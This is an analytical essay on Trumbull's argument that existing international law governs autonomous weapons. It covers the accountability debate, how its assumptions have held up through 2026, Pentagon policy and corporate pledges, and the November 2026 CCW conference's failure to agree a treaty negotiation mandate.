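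Heller questions whether autonomous weapons would create a larger accountability gap than the one that already exists. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has committed no war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. The same is true of a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot when only a few civilians are there, if dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. He argues that accountability gives no reason to ban autonomous weapons unless they cause more such cases than human soldiers do.

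He also thinks involving many people could make a conviction easier, because only one of them needs to have known of the danger. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This looks optimistic, since aiding and abetting normally requires that someone else commit a crime, and on these facts the officer hasn't.

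His point about commanders is stronger. In the Naser Orić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors can convict a superior without identifying the individual perpetrators, as long as they show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under his control. The ruling would help if someone on a programming team had committed a crime and nobody could tell who, but not if each member knew only one harmless-looking fact.

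Bo objects that human and machine errors are hard to separate, and that militaries publish too little about human targeting mistakes to compare the two fairly. She points to Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies people as potential targets. A source told +972 Magazine that personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing. Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon, because a human makes the final decision, but a mistaken strike could still result from both a bad recommendation and a careless check.

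Bo also does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. She expects criminal law to focus more on failures of supervision and on whether people could foresee and understand the risks they took, which would bring it closer to Trumbull's recklessness threshold. But she warns against blaming whoever was nearest to the machine. Studies found that as aircraft became more automated, pilots were still held responsible for accidents even though they controlled less of the flight. Trumbull's commander could end up in the same position if courts found it easier to judge the launch than the months of design and testing before it.

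Heller could still answer that a bad record of punishing human mistakes is a reason to reform the law for every weapon, not to ban one kind. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, had already argued that accountability is the wrong basis for deciding on a ban. Bo reports that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so no court has tested these predictions.

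### How readers received the article

There is little evidence of how readers received Trumbull's article itself. The only readily available piece devoted to it is a summary in The Regulatory Review, written for people interested in policy and regulation. The summary reports the difficulties Trumbull admits but no other scholar's objections to his thesis, and it doesn't assess whether the recklessness threshold would work. It brought the argument to more readers, but it isn't evidence that they accepted it.

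There is no clear record of a law-review article, book or official paper adopting Trumbull's answer on accountability, though other writers may cite the article in footnotes that general searches miss. The Geneva expert group affirmed in 2022 that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, as Pacholska notes. That agrees with Trumbull, but it is a general rule of international law that diplomats could have taken from many other sources.

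Citations of Trumbull's later work are easier to find. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), which argues for meaningful human control of AI in the US Defense Department, cites him on how to regulate AI internationally. The citation is to his 2024 Lawfare essay, which discusses three approaches to a binding treaty.

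## Which of its assumptions about technology and diplomacy still hold?

Trumbull's legal argument relies on assumptions about what weapons can do and how armies will use them. For example, if a weapon selected which kinds of targets to attack, it would be much harder to treat the commander's decision to launch it as the decision that matters. Events in 2025 and 2026 bear on four of these assumptions.

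### Highly autonomous weapons lie mostly in the future

Trumbull's title refers to "future weapons", but his definition of an autonomous weapon covered the Harpy, which already existed. The Regulatory Review opened its summary of the article with a scene in which a drone flies up to a pedestrian and shoots, which it called fiction.

Whether that future has arrived depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. In June 2026, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* described them as "already a reality", using a definition broad enough to include guns that shoot down missiles. In August, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General were talking about machines that target people, and warned only that weapons able to kill people without human involvement could soon be used, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules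 on autonomous weapons*.

In a November Associated Press story on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely deployed. Their claim that deployment is limited is fairly credible, because activists who want an urgent treaty have little reason to play down how common these weapons are.

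UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, the year Trumbull's article appeared. The experts said operators had programmed the drones to attack without a data link, but did not establish that any drone had selected and killed someone by itself.

The assumption is therefore out of date for weapons that find individual targets of a type people have specified, but it still holds for the "fully autonomous" weapon that would assess without human input whether a bridge or a warehouse is a military objective.

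### Humans will still choose the type of target

Much of the autonomy in Ukraine's drone war is homing, in which software guides a drone to a target that a person has chosen. For example, a pilot picks out a truck on a video feed, and the software keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link. Because the pilot chose that truck, the drone is semi-autonomous under Trumbull's definitions. It would be autonomous if the pilot instead sent it to search an area for trucks and it attacked whichever one it found.

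A phrase like "independently strike" could describe an attack whether or not the machine selected the target, and the wreckage would look much the same. Counts of "AI drones" in Ukraine or elsewhere are therefore poor evidence of how often machines select targets.

In both attacks, a person chose trucks as the target. In his 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Trumbull expects this to continue "at least for the foreseeable future".

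None of the reported cases shows a weapon inventing its own category of target, so the assumption that humans choose the category probably still holds. But that choice protects civilians less well when the category is "enemy fighters" than when it is "tanks", because a fighter may surrender and a tank is a military objective by nature. This helps explain why the UN and the ICRC want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whoever chose the category. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

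### Weapons may go on learning after deployment

Unpredictable behavior after launch worries Trumbull most in weapons that keep learning in the field. In 2025 he still raised such behavior as a possibility, writing that a weapon that learns while activated may change its behavior "without human input".

There is little public evidence that armies have fielded such weapons. In the Army scenario, engineers retrain sensors to recognize tanks covered in tires. This is a different kind of change because people make it between missions, and they can test the new version and tell the commander about it before she launches it.

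The possibility remains, though frequent software updates look like the more immediate problem. Diplomats are still discussing it, and the UN and the ICRC want to prohibit weapons whose operators can't predict the outcome, whether the unpredictability comes from the design or arises during use.

### Experience will show what reasonable use is

Trumbull expected the reasonable-commander standard to become clearer as armies gained experience, but this has barely begun to happen. If autonomous strikes on people or vehicles are still rare, there are few decisions to compare, and armies keep the details of many of them secret.

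The institutions that might turn experience into norms are also new. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring together and improve American drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later, the officials building it were still setting near-term deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command might eventually collect the kind of record Trumbull had in mind. But many military drones have human pilots, and experience with those is little help in judging when it is reasonable to let a machine pick the target.

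Trumbull's 2025 post adds that a commander can keep a drone away from schools or shorten its search only if its designers gave her those controls and someone trained her to use them. Without both, years of use might show only that the weapon is hard to use lawfully.

### Could a machine make the legal judgments itself?

Trumbull deliberately left this question out in 2020, and later evidence hasn't settled it. Armies and companies can mostly measure recognition, such as how often a drone correctly identifies an armored vehicle. But a drone could identify every tank correctly and still be unable to judge proportionality, such as whether destroying a tank is worth the lives of a family sheltering beside it.

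A useful test would give the same realistic cases to experienced commanders and a machine, then ask other commanders to judge the decisions without knowing which were the machine's. The test would still have limits, because commanders disagree about proportionality and there is often no agreed right answer.

A good result would matter less to Trumbull's argument than it might seem, because the commander would keep her legal duty however capable the machine was, though she would have a better reason to rely on it. A good result also would not satisfy critics who think it is wrong for an algorithm to decide who dies, even if it decides well.

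### Company pledges and Pentagon policy

Private companies still develop much of the technology for civilian uses, so a ban would be at least as hard to verify as Trumbull thought in 2020. But in February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and dropped the 2018 pledge that he had cited as an example of corporate restraint.

The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

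Corporate restraint is a poor substitute for law, because a company can abandon a pledge whenever its strategy changes, and one that keeps its limits may lose the government as a customer. Neither case shows that existing law is inadequate.

Government policy has also changed. In January 2023, the Biden administration replaced the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 but kept the central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to Tan Jingjing (2026), who summarized a Washington Post investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

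It is unclear what the update will change. It may revise the definitions, which Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update but not replace. Tan notes that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Trumbull made the same complaint in 2020.

The revision matters to Trumbull's argument because he has used the directive as a model of good practice since 2020. In 2025 he cited it to explain why American weapons give commanders adjustable limits. Those limits help civilians only as long as the directive requires them, and an administration can rewrite it without asking Congress or other countries.

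### Three kinds of treaty

By October 2024, Trumbull had left the State Department and was taking the idea of a treaty much more seriously. In his Lawfare essay *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons*, Trumbull (2024) responded to the UN Secretary-General's call for states to conclude a treaty by 2026 and compared three approaches, which states could also combine.

One approach is to prohibit autonomous weapons as a category, as states did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Trumbull thinks this is unlikely to work because states don't agree on a definition. France reserves the term for machines that can change their own rules of operation, while most countries use a broader definition that includes the Harpy and many missile defenses. He also argues that autonomy is a capability and isn't inherently wrong. Autopilots made flying safer, and a weapon that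 could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians would raise few concerns under international humanitarian law. Even a weapon that couldn't always do so might be lawful if used far from any town.

These are good objections to banning autonomy as such, but they are weaker against a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people, Trumbull's own example of this approach. Drafters could define that category by what the weapon attacks, without deciding how autonomous it is or how good its software must be.

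The second approach would require states to keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Most states in the Geneva expert group supported this, but the United States and some others objected that the phrase is vague and wrongly suggests physical control. For instance, nobody physically controls an anti-vehicle mine once soldiers have laid it.

Trumbull is more open to a duty of human involvement than the US government, his former employer. He points out that IHL already contains vague standards, such as "all feasible precautions", which leave armies some discretion and become clearer as states apply them. The United States had also joined a 2021 statement that the human element must remain central in the use of force. It later proposed, with nine other countries, that states should develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control their effects as the law requires.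 It is hard to specify how much human involvement is enough, and the expert group had failed to agree on that.

Trumbull prefers the third approach, a treaty that would require weapons reviews, rigorous testing, risk assessments and training. States might have to repeat a review during a weapon's life or before using it in a new environment. The expert group had already agreed that such safeguards were important. A treaty would also create new obligations for the United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel, none of which is a party to Additional Protocol I.

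Trumbull sees the main obstacle as political. Many states in the Global South and Europe fear that a treaty about testing alone would legitimize the weapons, so they would probably reject one without a prohibition or a duty of human control. He therefore advises the United States to expect some duty of this kind and to help write it.

Trumbull calls a binding instrument "seemingly inevitable" and urges the United States to help shape it, even if the country never joins. An expansive treaty written without American input could damage the United States' reputation and make it harder for the country to fight alongside allies who had joined. He prefers a modest treaty that Russia and China could also accept, with a non-binding annex of good practices such as limiting a weapon's search area and making it deactivate itself.

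Trumbull still holds many of the positions in the 2020 article. He opposes banning autonomous weapons as a category, thinks a weapon's quality and use matter more than its autonomy, and takes the CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war as a model. He would also have preferred the expert group to develop shared understandings and good practices, and to identify gaps in the law, before negotiating new rules.

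Trumbull's larger change of position is on what should be binding. In 2020 he recommended non-binding good practices for testing and thought new regulation would probably be counterproductive. In 2024 he wanted a treaty to require reviews and testing, and he wrote that new rules "may be warranted" for weapons that nobody contemplated in 1977. He also accepted that a treaty can express a society's values as well as fill a legal gap, so showing that existing law is sufficient would not end the demand for a treaty.

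Trumbull's claim that existing law applies to every autonomous weapon can stand even if several leading military powers have no treaty duty to review their weapons. But the lack of such a duty would weaken the claim that existing law is enough, because his argument depends heavily on reviews to discover problems such as a drone that attacks school buses.

### What happened in Geneva

Trumbull expected negotiations on a binding instrument to begin in some forum "within the next few years." The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on November 16, 2026, was the obvious place to start them.

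At the expert group's September session, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from the draft text, according to Tan Jingjing's summary of the Washington Post investigation. The deleted passages called for weapons to operate predictably and reliably, for users to consider ethics, and for humans to review military targets that AI had identified. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reported the removal of the human review provision.

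Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) treats the votes of 163 countries for a UN resolution on October 29 as evidence of wide support for international controls. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted one in 2027. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although that total includes states that were merely open to negotiating a treaty.

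But a CCW decision needs consensus, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority weakened its proposal. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which advocates for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but his account of the wording is detailed. The majority began the week wanting to negotiate a binding protocol. By the early hours of Saturday, November 21, it was offering an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions".

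The Associated Press confirmed that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

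Russia argued in Geneva that existing international humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, which is close to Trumbull's 2020 thesis. The United States preferred non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules.

It is a little harder to say who was responsible for the outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations, which fits Løvold's account of the final night. Activists also blamed the United States, and its position and the September edits give them some grounds.

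Judging by this result, Trumbull was too optimistic about the CCW. In 2023 its members asked the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding its legal nature, and he took this as a sign that military powers might be becoming more open to a treaty. Three years later the group is allowed to draft the instrument itself, but its legal nature is still undecided. This is some progress, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", but it doesn't start treaty negotiations.

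Trumbull was right that the United States would insist on a non-binding instrument. It also took the active role he had recommended, but used it mainly to remove safeguards. The deleted words on reliability come close to what his preferred treaty would require states to test. The compromise that failed overnight, with binding and non-binding elements, resembled his proposal for a modest treaty with a voluntary annex. If Russia would not accept even a mandate to negotiate such an instrument, a treaty that all the major military powers could join looks further away than it did in 2024.

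A binding instrument could still come from another forum. Løvold thinks states that want one will now have to look outside the CCW, to a forum where Russia couldn't veto it. Trumbull considered that route in his essay and thought a treaty without the military powers might slowly build a norm against autonomous weapons, but would do little for the foreseeable future to stop those powers from developing them.
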